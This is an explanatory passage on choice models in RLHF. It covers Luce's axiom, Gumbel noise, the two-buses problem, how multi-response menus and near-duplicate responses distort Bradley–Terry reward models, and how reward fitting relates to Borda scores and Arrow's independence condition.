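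The Plackett–Luce model, often used to analyse rankings, applies the softmax repeatedly. It treats first place as a choice from the full menu, second place as a choice from what remains, and so on. With values of 3, 2 and 5 for A, B and C, the ranking C, A, B has probability 5/10 × 3/5 = 30%. Unlike Bradley–Terry on pairs, this model uses Luce's axiom during training, because the same values must fit choices from menus of different sizes.

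### Where the noise comes from

Luce's axiom restricts choice probabilities but doesn't explain why choices vary. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed in 1927 that they vary because random noise is added to each alternative's fixed score at each choice, and the person picks the alternative with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model. In Thurstone's best-known version, the noise is normally distributed.

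For pairs, normal noise and Bradley–Terry give almost the same predictions. If people prefer A to B 67% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, normal noise implies that they prefer A to C 86.5% of the time, and Bradley–Terry implies 85.7%. Telling these apart would take several thousand comparisons of A with C, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. Yellott notes that Luce published a table of such near-identical predictions in 1959.

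Luce's axiom holds exactly if the noise for each alternative independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that the noise is at most x is then exp(−e^−x). Yellott attributes this discovery to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley.

Their result is easiest to understand as a race. Each alternative has an alarm clock that rings at a random time. At every instant, a clock's chance of ringing is proportional to its alternative's value, however long it has been running, so the ringing times are exponentially distributed. If A, B and C have values of 3, 2 and 5, A's clock rings first with probability 3/10, which is A's share of the total value. Taking minus the logarithm of each time gives the alternative's reward plus Gumbel noise. The first clock to ring then has the highest total, so picking the highest total gives exactly the softmax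 probabilities.

The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, which gives Bradley–Terry for pairs. Yellott showed that, when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for each alternative, other distributions also give Bradley–Terry for pairs, although Yellott found them unappealing. Once choices from menus of three are included, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's axiom. A perfect Bradley–Terry fit on pairs therefore doesn't determine the choices from three, even if there are no hidden groups in the population.

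Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from a weaker assumption than Luce's axiom. Suppose a host lets a guest choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a cup of milk. If the host instead puts out ten identical cups of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that, among random utility models with independent noise of this kind, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of cups. The assumption applies only when the host multiplies all the drinks equally. Luce's axiom also has consequences when the host adds only cups of coffee, and these are much less plausible.

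In a reward model, the noise can represent differences between annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a true reward, that an annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator then picks the response with the higher total. If these biases are independent and Gumbel-distributed, the choice probabilities follow a Bradley–Terry model. Independence means that an annotator's bias towards one response is unrelated to their bias towards another, but someone who dislikes a joke in one response will probably dislike it in a paraphrase too.

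### Debreu's objection and the two buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book. McFadden summarizes the objection in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) as being that Luce's model gives two similar alternatives too high a combined probability.

The most familiar version of the story, associated with Daniel McFadden, is about commuters. Half go to work by car and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. *Debreu's choice model* describes the expected result, in which the car keeps its 1/2 share and each bus gets 1/4.

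Luce's axiom instead implies that the car and the two buses each get a third of the travellers. The car and the blue bus have equal values because they are equally popular, and the two buses have equal values because they are interchangeable. A third of the drivers would therefore switch to a bus when a second colour is added. With nine more colours, the car's share would fall to 1/12.

Every pair in this story splits evenly, just as in the population with two halves, so a Bradley–Terry model would again fit the pairs perfectly and assign equal rewards. The same pairwise data are compatible with different probabilities for a choice among all three options, including 1/3 each, 5/14, 4/14 and 5/14, or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For a language model, the buses could be two paraphrases of one answer and the car a different answer. Violations of Luce's axiom like this one can also damage trained reward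 models.

Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise does not solve the problem if the noise remains independent. The three alternatives have equal scores and the same kind of noise, so by symmetry each has the highest total a third of the time. McFadden used the example of a pony and two bicycles to make the more general point that any model based only on the alternatives' average scores, and not on how similar they are, will have trouble with such cases.

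McFadden's argument uses a property of these models that Amos Tversky called order independence. If people choose the pony more often than the first bicycle when all three are available, the pony must be the stronger competitor, so the second bicycle should do worse in a two-way choice against the pony than against the first bicycle. But it gets half the choices in both. When all three are available, the bicycles compete mainly with each other, and a single score for each alternative cannot represent this.

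### Models that relax the axiom

Economists have developed several models that account for similarity. In a probit model with correlated noise, the two buses can share most of their noise. A commuter who is in the mood for one bus is then usually in the mood for the other, and the car keeps nearly half of the choices. The correlations have to differ from pair to pair, because Yellott shows that giving every pair the same correlation changes nothing: noise common to all the alternatives cancels when people compare them. In 1976 McFadden considered the correlated probit model the most promising flexible model but thought the calculations impractical for menus of more than four alternatives.

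Nested logit groups similar alternatives into nests. Ratios stay constant within a nest but can change between nests. A number λ between 0 and 1 controls how independent the members of a nest are. If the car and the two buses each have a value of 1, the buses together count as 2^λ. When λ is 1, they count as 2 and the model reduces to Luce's. When λ is 1/2, they count as 1.41 and the car gets 41% of choices. As λ approaches 0, they count as a single bus and the car gets half. The modeller has to choose the nests, which is easier for cars and buses than for free-form text.

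Mixed logit drops the assumption that everyone has the same values. Each person follows Luce's axiom, and the model averages their choice probabilities over the population. The example with two halves is a small mixed logit model. In a similar one, half the commuters give the car a value of 100 and each bus a value of 1, and the other half give the car 1 and each bus 100. The car then gets 49% and each bus gets 25%, which is close to Debreu's prediction.

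| Model | What it assumes about the two buses | Car's share when both buses run |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's model (logit) | Independent Gumbel noise | 1/3 |
| Probit with independent noise | Independent normal noise | 1/3 |
| Probit with correlated noise | The buses share some of their noise | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nested logit | The buses form one nest | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Mixed logit, as in the example | People who like one bus also like the other | 49% |

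McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired, under mild conditions. Population-level violations of Luce's axiom are therefore not evidence that any individual violates it. The theorem does not determine which mixture to use or how many types of people it needs, although McFadden and Train cite simulations in which fairly simple mixtures worked well.

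Mixed logit still cannot represent the diner who switches to spaghetti after hearing about the lobster. Each person in the mixture satisfies regularity, so the average does too, and adding an alternative can never raise another's share.

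## What goes wrong when people's choices break Luce's axiom?

People break Luce's axiom in predictable ways. If developers fit a softmax to choices from menus of three or more responses, the reward model can favour the kind of response that most people like less. Menus of two avoid this failure, so it mostly doesn't show up in ordinary RLHF data, which usually compares two responses.

### How people break the axiom

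In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood et al. (2013) name three effects as central to research on how a menu influences choice: the similarity effect (Tversky, 1972), the attraction effect (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) and the compromise effect (Simonson, 1989). Suppose people are choosing between a thorough answer, A, and a short one, B, when a third answer is added to the menu.

| Effect | The third answer | What tends to happen |
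|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Much like A, and about as good | It takes more choices from A than from B |
| Attraction | As long as A but less thorough | A gains on B |
| Compromise | Longer and more thorough than A | A, now the middle option, gains on B |

All three effects change the ratio of A's share to B's, which Luce's axiom forbids, but not always in the same direction. A third answer resembling A lowers the ratio if it is a serious rival, but raises it if it is a decoy, an answer clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines the attraction effect as a reversal in which B beats A when they are the only options, but A beats B once the decoy is added. If the decoy raises A's own share, as Huber and his co-authors reported, people's choices also break regularity, so no random utility model can reproduce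 them, however its noise is correlated.

Tversky explained the similarity effect with a model called elimination by aspects. In this model, a person picks one feature that matters to them, drops every option without it, and repeats this until one option remains. Someone choosing a film might first drop everything but comedies and then anything over two hours. Two nearly identical films are usually kept or dropped together, so adding the second mostly takes choices away from the first.

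Exploring Economics' *The Quirks of Human Decisions* describes how Tversky tested elimination by aspects on people who judged numbers of dots, chose between gambles and picked college applicants. Elimination by aspects made the best predictions for the gambles and applicants, but a more conventional model did better for the dots. Chatbot responses differ in many ways, including accuracy, tone and length, so choosing between them is probably more like choosing between applicants than judging dots.

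Luce's axiom is hard to test precisely because estimates of a ratio are unreliable when the probabilities are small. Ahn, Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Average choice*, note that Luce calculated in 1959 that a reliable test would need several thousand observations. RLHF data sets rarely have that many, since they typically use each response in only one comparison. There is more evidence from outside RLHF. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, cite a 2016 study by Austin Benson, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins as showing that many data sets of real choices violate the axiom.

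A psychology study that reports violations of "independence from irrelevant alternatives" may not have tested Luce's axiom itself. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, use the term for a condition equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity: if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Luce's model implies this condition, so violations of it also count against Luce's axiom. But choices can satisfy the condition and still violate Luce's axiom, as they do in the normal-noise model.

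### A test on an AI system

An AI system can answer the same question thousands of times, which makes Luce's axiom much easier to test. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the results of 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial service that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The texts were mostly customer requests, and the options were possible topics. The researchers knew of no earlier direct measurement of this kind.

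They measured how the odds of the correct topic against its strongest rival changed when they added a third topic. Every kind of addition shifted the odds by more than random variation between calls could explain. In the two main data sets, the odds typically rose or fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.7. Even adding an unrelated topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the odds. With 255 options on the list, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical factor was about 2.8.

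The researchers also added a paraphrase of the rival topic. The table compares Jev's average probabilities with the predictions of Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects.

| | Before | After, observed | After, Luce's axiom | After, elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct topic | 65.6% | 64.0% | about 49% | 65.6% |
| Rival | 34.4% | 23.6% | about 25.5% | 17.2% |
| Paraphrase of rival | not on offer | 12.4% | about 25.5% | 17.2% |

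The probability Jev gave the paraphrase came almost entirely from the original wording, as elimination by aspects predicts, but Jev did not treat the two wordings as equal. Adding a topic similar to the rival also lowered the rival's probability. Jev therefore showed a similarity effect and no attraction effect.

A smaller model, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities, much as a reward model does, and its odds hardly moved. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each topic also made its scores stable, but its highest-scoring topic was correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

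These tasks have right answers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models that judge which response is better. But they show that a system that processes the whole menu at once need not obey Luce's axiom. Developers who replace human annotators with such a system can't assume that its choices will fit a softmax model.

### Dog, cat and feline

Xu and colleagues showed in 2023 how such violations can affect a reward model. They start with a language model that guesses a person's favourite pet by sending one of three messages: "dog", "cat" or "feline". Half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Those who prefer cats like "cat" and "feline" equally.

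If the menu is "dog" and "cat", each gets half the choices. If "feline" joins the menu, dog lovers still choose "dog", and cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A softmax with equal rewards instead predicts 1/3 each, the same mistake as with the red and blue buses.

Xu and colleagues explain these choices with a dichotomy model, which has two types of people and two types of message. Each person wants one type of message and picks at random among the messages of that type on the menu. Real preferences are less clear-cut, but almost any response in ordinary language has paraphrases that a reader would value about equally. Someone who prefers dogs has no reason to switch to cats when the menu gains another message about cats, so breaking Luce's axiom in this way is not a lapse of judgment.

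### How a majority can lose

Suppose that 60% of people want one type of answer and 40% want the other. The menu has two answers of the majority's type and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two answers, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

A softmax can match these shares exactly, with values of 3, 3 and 4. The minority's answer then has a higher reward than either of the majority's answers, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With only one answer of each type on the menu, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's answer would have had the higher reward, by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Adding a second answer that most people like therefore reverses the ranking.

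The rewards fit the data from the three-answer menu perfectly, so developers can't detect the error from that data. The predictions are wrong when developers use the same rewards for a different menu. In a choice between the minority's answer and a single majority answer, the rewards predict that the minority's answer will win 57% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

The next stage of RLHF can enlarge the error. Under the standard objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model gives the majority's type of answer 80% of the time. With the rewards above, this falls to about 18% if β is 0.1, but only to 75% if β is 1.

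Xu and colleagues prove a more extreme result, in which the majority's type disappears altogether as the data set grows. The disappearance depends partly on their version of the objective, where the penalty matters less as data are added, but the direction of the error does not. They prove the same result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward model.

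### How large a majority has to be

In practice, developers usually fill a menu by sampling from the language model, so the mix of answers varies. Let ζ be the share of samples that are of the majority's type, and let n be the number of responses on each menu. Xu and colleagues prove that the minority's type gets the higher reward if the majority's share of the population is below

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

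F is the average share of majority-type responses on menus that contain both types. Menus with only one type don't matter, because people choosing from them can't show which type they prefer. If both types had equal rewards, the softmax would predict that people choose the majority's type from mixed menus with average frequency F. If they choose it less often, training has to lower its reward.

With 80% of samples of the majority's type and menus of four, the calculation is

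F(0.8) = (0.8 − 0.4096) / (1 − 0.4096 − 0.0016) = 0.3904 / 0.5888 ≈ 0.66.

About 70% of the mixed menus contain three majority-type responses, 26% contain two and 4% contain one, so the average share of majority-type responses is the same 66%. A majority of 60% is below that, so the reward model ranks the minority's type higher.

| Responses on each menu | Majority needed when 80% of samples are of its type |
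|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |
| Very many | 80% |

Longer menus therefore make the problem worse. The problem also gets worse when the language model already tends to produce what most people want, because the popular responses then compete with one another more often. If the model produces both types equally often, the threshold is 50% for menus of any size. If it rarely produces the majority's type, the error reverses and makes that type seem more popular than it is.

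### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a real reward model would make this mistake. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models correctly answered no, but GPT-3.5 tended to be concise, while GPT-4 usually added some information about Oppenheimer.

GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each menu, the researchers told it to look for a concise answer with probability 0.3 and an informative one with probability 0.7. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the menu had two responses or four.

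The researchers trained a reward model on each of two sets of 800 menus. Every menu in the first set had one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response, while every menu in the second had one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. They based the reward models on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, tested them on 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| | Trained on pairs | Trained on menus of four |
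|---|---|---|
| Simulated annotators who chose GPT-4 | about 70% | about 70% |
| Test pairs where the reward model predicted the choice | about 70% | below 50% |
| Response that usually got the higher reward | GPT-4's | GPT-3.5's |

After training on menus of four responses, the reward model did worse than chance. Each menu had three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response. Annotators chose a GPT-4 response 70% of the time, or about 23% for each, and the GPT-3.5 response 30% of the time. A softmax with equal rewards would have given the three GPT-4 responses 75% of the choices. Because their actual share was slightly lower, the fitted rewards favoured GPT-3.5.

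The paper's explanation contains an error. In its example, an annotator picks a concise response over an informative one 2/5 of the time, and the paper states that Luce's axiom would raise this to 2/3 if there were three informative responses. The axiom would lower it to 2/11, because each informative response keeps a weight of 3 against the concise response's 2. The error doesn't affect the experiment.

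The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a neural network trained on real text, not just in a model with one adjustable reward for each type. It doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers report similar results for other prompts but present only one, and they chose a mix of responses that put the majority just below the threshold. If 80% of the simulated annotators had favoured GPT-4, each of its three responses would have received about 27% of the choices, and GPT-3.5's response would have received 20%.

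### Why pairs escape

When a menu has only two responses, one of each type, no paraphrase can split the vote. The type that more people want wins more often, so training gives it the higher reward. This is why F is exactly 50% for pairs, however lopsided the sampling is.

The protection holds only when there are two types of response. With three or more, the number of near-copies of one response can also affect pairwise training, but that problem involves Arrow's condition, not the softmax used for larger menus.

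Comparing responses only in pairs also doesn't avoid the problem for methods that use Luce's axiom after training. One example is inclusive learning, which aims to make a language model reflect the range of people's preferences instead of always giving the most popular answer. If 60% of people want one type of answer, the model should give that type 60% of the time. The method treats the probability that the language model produces a response as that response's value in Luce's model.

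Suppose that every training pair has one response of each type, and people choose the majority's type 60% of the time. The language model fits these data if each majority-type response is 1.5 times as probable as each minority-type response. But if there are ten possible responses of the majority's type and 100 of the minority's, the total probability of the majority's type is

(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + 100) = 15/115 ≈ 13%.

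With ten responses of each type, the figure would have been the intended 60%. With 1,000 of the minority's type, it would be 1.5%. The fitted ratios are right for every pair, but it is a mistake to apply them to everything the language model could write, which is in effect one enormous menu.

Xu and colleagues prove that another method, sequence likelihood calibration, fails in the same way. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more paraphrases than one that takes ten. People might then rarely get the short idea, even if most of them wanted it.

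### Turning lists into pairs

Developers have good reasons to show people more than two responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and some products offer more than two options anyway. Xu and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests several replies to a customer-service worker, whose choice becomes training data.

Standard reward modelling still mostly uses pairs. Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that developers often convert rankings of several responses into pairwise labels. Some methods train on whole rankings, such as RRHF, which Raheja and Pochhi mention. In 2023, Xu and colleagues suggested converting rankings to pairs as a possible remedy, but warned that this might have its own flaws.

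Whether conversion works depends on what the annotators provided. The Oppenheimer menus have one concise response and three informative ones. Suppose that 70% of annotators want an informative response. If annotators name only their favourite, the obvious conversion records that it beat each of the others. An annotator who picks the concise response then produces three wins for it over informative responses, while one who picks an informative response produces only one win over the concise response and two over other informative responses.

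| What annotators provide | Wins for concise over informative, per menu | Wins for informative over concise, per menu | Type with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Concise |
| Full ranking | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | Informative |

Converting favourites into pairs puts the concise response ahead 9 to 7, the same ratio that the softmax would have fitted to the original menus. Full rankings solve the problem. Annotators who want an informative response rank all three informative responses above the concise one, so each of the three correctly beats it 70 to 30.

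Full rankings help even without conversion. In the example with shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, suppose people rank all three answers. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to their rankings gives each majority-type answer twice the value of the minority-type answer. The model therefore predicts a win rate of 67% for a majority of 60%, which is too high, but it puts the right type ahead.

### Models that allow for mixed populations

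Another response is to keep the larger menus and replace the single softmax. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) assume that annotators belong to a small number of hidden types. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and training a separate language model for each type. Choices within each type follow a softmax, so this is a version of the mixed logit model.

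MixDPO, which *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits to Imai and colleagues, also averages choice probabilities over a population. It learns a distribution of preference sensitivity across people instead of assuming everyone has the same sensitivity.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the correlated probit model instead of separate types. Unlike a single softmax, this model can predict what else a person will like from what they have already chosen.

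Both approaches need suitable data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any such model, infinitely many others with different correlations give the same choice probabilities for every pair. But if people pick a favourite from every menu of three, their choice probabilities determine the average scores and correlations, apart from an arbitrary scale and starting point.

Chidambaram and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about hidden types. These types may be impossible to detect from pairwise choices, as in the earlier example of a population with two opposite halves. With infinitely many annotators, one choice per annotator from a menu of three is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. This requires that rewards be a weighted sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that annotators' tastes be unrelated to which responses they see.

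The distinction matters to anyone who wants to avoid polarizing answers. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about the worse-off half would prefer the first. One pairwise choice per annotator can't distinguish the two responses, but they note that two choices can be enough, so menus of three are not the only solution.

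### What the new models have achieved

The experiments so far support the theory more clearly than they show a practical gain. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice. The table gives the accuracy of the best language model for each personality.

| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2, its opposite | Personality 3 |
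|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, trained on pairs | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, trained on pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, trained on menus of three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, with known personalities | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Menus of three improved accuracy for the two opposing groups and slightly reduced it for the third. But accuracy for the two opposing groups remained far below what was possible with known personalities and plenty of data, so even when the data contain enough information in principle, it can still be hard to extract.

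Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether their correlated model could use a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items the person would prefer. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal average scores, the model was right 79% of the time when trained on menus of three. It did no better than chance when trained on pairs, and neither did the single softmax.

On real ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films, the gain over the softmax was small. It was largest for one set of sushi rankings (68% against 66%) and close to zero for most of the film data. The researchers explain that some items in these data are more popular than others, which a softmax already captures. When trained on pairs, the correlated model was usually slightly worse than the softmax, so its extra flexibility didn't help without better data.

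The correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose the best two kinds of sushi for a menu. The softmax selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which had the highest average scores. The correlated model trained on menus of three replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who are less keen on tuna. More people found their favourite on that menu.

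## Does a Bradley–Terry reward model satisfy Arrow's condition?

A Bradley–Terry reward model does not satisfy Arrow's condition. Training can reverse its ranking of two responses when annotators change only their opinion of a third, because the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score and the Borda rule violates the condition.

The proof uses the idealised case from the first section, with a finite list of responses to one prompt and every pair compared equally often. Real reward models have less data and less freedom, which adds problems but does not remove this one.

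### Why rewards follow Borda scores

Let p(A, B) be the share of annotators who prefer A to B. The model predicts a share of σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' answers most probable, which means minimizing a loss. The loss for one pair is

−p(A, B) ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(B, A) ln σ(r(B) − r(A)),

and the total loss is the sum over all pairs. Raising r(A) slightly changes the loss for this pair at the rate

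σ(r(A) − r(B)) − p(A, B),

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all of A's rivals. A's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The model can be wrong about every single pair and still get every response's average right.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Imagine an extra response with reward t that competes once against every response on the list, and let f(t) be its predicted number of wins. A larger t makes every win more likely, so f always increases with t. If t equals r(A), the extra response has the same predicted results as A against A's rivals, plus half a win against A itself:

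f(r(A)) = (sum of p(A, B) over A's rivals) + 1/2.

The same function f applies to every response. The response with more wins must therefore have the higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered the equation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated the ranking result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, with a small penalty on large rewards because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. The penalty adds a multiple of r(A) to f(r(A)), and the sum increases with the reward, so the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

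Siththaranjan and colleagues apply this theorem to anything that affects the answers but that the reward model can't see, so the "voters" don't have to be different people. For example, some annotators may have judged how helpful the responses were while others judged how harmless they were. A single reward model trained on both sets of answers combines the two criteria by Borda score, whether or not its developers intended this.

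### Two profiles on the same menu

Suppose five annotators rank three responses, R, G and B, named after the colours in an experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues. The table shows two profiles that differ only in where the first two annotators place G, with wins totalled over all five annotators.

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | R, G, B | R, B, G |
| Three annotators | B, R, G | B, R, G |
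| Wins for R | 7 | 7 |
| Wins for B | 6 | 8 |
| Wins for G | 2 | 0 |
| Fitted rewards | R 1.55, B 1.24, G 0 | B above R by 0.41, G infinitely far below |

In both profiles, two annotators prefer R to B and three prefer B to R. Arrow's condition therefore requires the same group ranking of R and B in both. But R has the higher reward in the first profile, and B does in the second.

In the first profile, the model predicts that 58% of people prefer R to B, when only 40% do. Errors in the other pairs offset this one. The model gives R an 82% chance of beating G, although R always wins, and gives B a 78% chance of beating G, although B wins only 60% of the time. R's two predicted chances add up to 1.4, which equals its 7 wins divided by the five annotators, and B's add up to 1.2, which equals its 6 wins divided by five.

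In the second profile, G never wins, so lowering its reward always reduces the loss slightly, and the loss has no minimum. As G's reward falls, the gap between the rewards for B and R approaches ln 1.5, or about 0.41, because the odds of B over R are 3 to 2. A penalty on large rewards keeps G's reward finite, and B's reward stays above R's.

The next stage of RLHF can again magnify these gaps. If the original language model gives R and B equally often and β is 0.1, training on the first profile's rewards makes R about 21 times as probable as B, while training on the second profile's rewards makes B about 58 times as probable as R.

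Annotators could exploit this, as voters can under the Borda rule. If the second profile contains everyone's honest opinions, the two annotators who want R to win can make it win by claiming to prefer G to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport.

Arrow's theorem implies that a Bradley–Terry reward model must sometimes violate his independence condition, because training with unconstrained scores and a penalty on large rewards meets his other four requirements.

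However, no reversal can occur between two profiles that Bradley–Terry fits exactly, because the rewards then rank each pair as the majority does. The model fits the first profile above poorly. Since B beats R by 3 to 2 and R always beats G, the product rule would require B to beat G every time, but B loses to G 40% of the time.

### Which responses developers sample

Arrow's condition assumes a fixed set of alternatives. In RLHF, developers choose which responses to compare, usually by sampling them from a language model, and this choice can also change the ranking.

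Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. If these are the only responses, A gets the higher reward. Now suppose we add B′, a copy of B with a typo, and everyone ranks it just below B.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| B′ | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B now gets the highest reward because it beats its copy every time, although most people prefer A to both versions of B.

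This is the first profile again with different names. Two people in five rank B, B′, A and the other three rank A, B, B′, so the rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for B′. For Borda scores, adding a response is closely related to changing people's opinions of it, though the two are not the same. A response that everyone ranks last adds the same amount to every other response's score, so it doesn't affect their order. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, represents candidates who do not run by placing them last in everyone's ranking. Adding B′ to the list therefore has the same effect on the order of A and B as moving it up from last place in some people's rankings, which is the kind of change Arrow's condition covers.

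Adding B′ raises B's reward here, whereas copies of B lower it when people choose a favourite from a list, because they split B's support. B overtakes A only if more than 80% of people prefer B to B′, which requires them to notice the typo. If they choose between the two at random, B's total is 0.9 and A stays ahead.

Perfect copies can change the ranking too, if there are at least three different kinds of response. In the majority cycle from the first section, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three tie with a Borda score of 1/2. If the developers sample C twice, and people choose between its two copies at random, B's score rises to 0.56 and A's falls to 0.44. This is because comparisons with C now count for more of each score, and most people prefer B to C and C to A.

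Halpern and colleagues explain that a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn response, so the score depends on how developers draw the responses. They expect near-copies to be common because language models tend to produce many versions of a few answers. The number of versions reflects the language model more than what people want.

### A loss that discounts near-copies

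Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a requirement that would prevent this. A method is robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of a response changes the existing rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the copy almost the same reward as the original. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty on large rewards fails this requirement.

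Their remedy is to weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response on the list. Training then multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of both responses.

For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the responses are at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response, at (0.9, 1), gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, so the other responses lose little influence. If all responses counted equally, adding the near-copy would have raised this weight from one-third to one-half.

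The weighted rewards rank responses by a weighted average win rate, in which beating one of many near-copies counts for less. This solves the problem of the two copies of C, because the three-way tie returns when A and B each have a weight of 1/3 and each copy of C has a weight of 1/6.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance received the highest average reward, but descriptions about art did once the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weighted loss, each topic received roughly the same average reward with or without the near-copies.

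The test used only one prompt, and the researchers chose the responses to show the problem. They note that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not divide so sharply by topic, and they do not estimate how often near-copies distort real reward models. The method also depends on a measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers must now decide when two responses count as close, instead of having to find duplicates.

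The guarantee assumes that people's preferences change only slightly when a response changes slightly. The typo breaks this assumption, since everyone prefers B to the nearly identical B′. If A has a weight of 1/2, each version of B has a weight of 1/4, and each response counts as tying with itself, B still scores higher than A, by 0.575 to 0.55. A would win only if the weight of B′ fell below 0.2.

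Weighting does not restore Arrow's condition either. When responses are spread evenly over the space, the weights are equal, so the method reduces to the standard one and the same reversal between R and B occurs.

### Training on majority labels

Developers often replace the annotators' individual answers with the majority's answer for each pair. Every p(A, B) then becomes 1 or 0, apart from ties, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority vote. Ranking by this score is the Copeland rule.

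The Copeland rule gives better results in some of these examples. B beats R and G by majority vote in both profiles, so it ranks first in both. In the typo example, A beats both versions of B, so the typo no longer matters. If the majority's preferences contain no cycle, the Copeland rule ranks every pair as the majority does.

But it still violates Arrow's condition, as the two profiles in the first section show. In the first profile, each alternative wins one majority vote, so all three tie. In the second, where only B has moved, B wins two votes, C wins one and A wins none, so C ranks above A.

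Extra copies can still affect the result. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, adding a second copy of C gives B two wins, while A still has one.

Majority labels also discard information, because a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. They require several people to judge the same pair, but many RLHF data sets use each response in only one comparison.

### When responses share parameters

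A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response, so it can't set each response's score independently. Fitting one comparison can therefore change the scores of responses that weren't part of it, which is another way to violate Arrow's condition.

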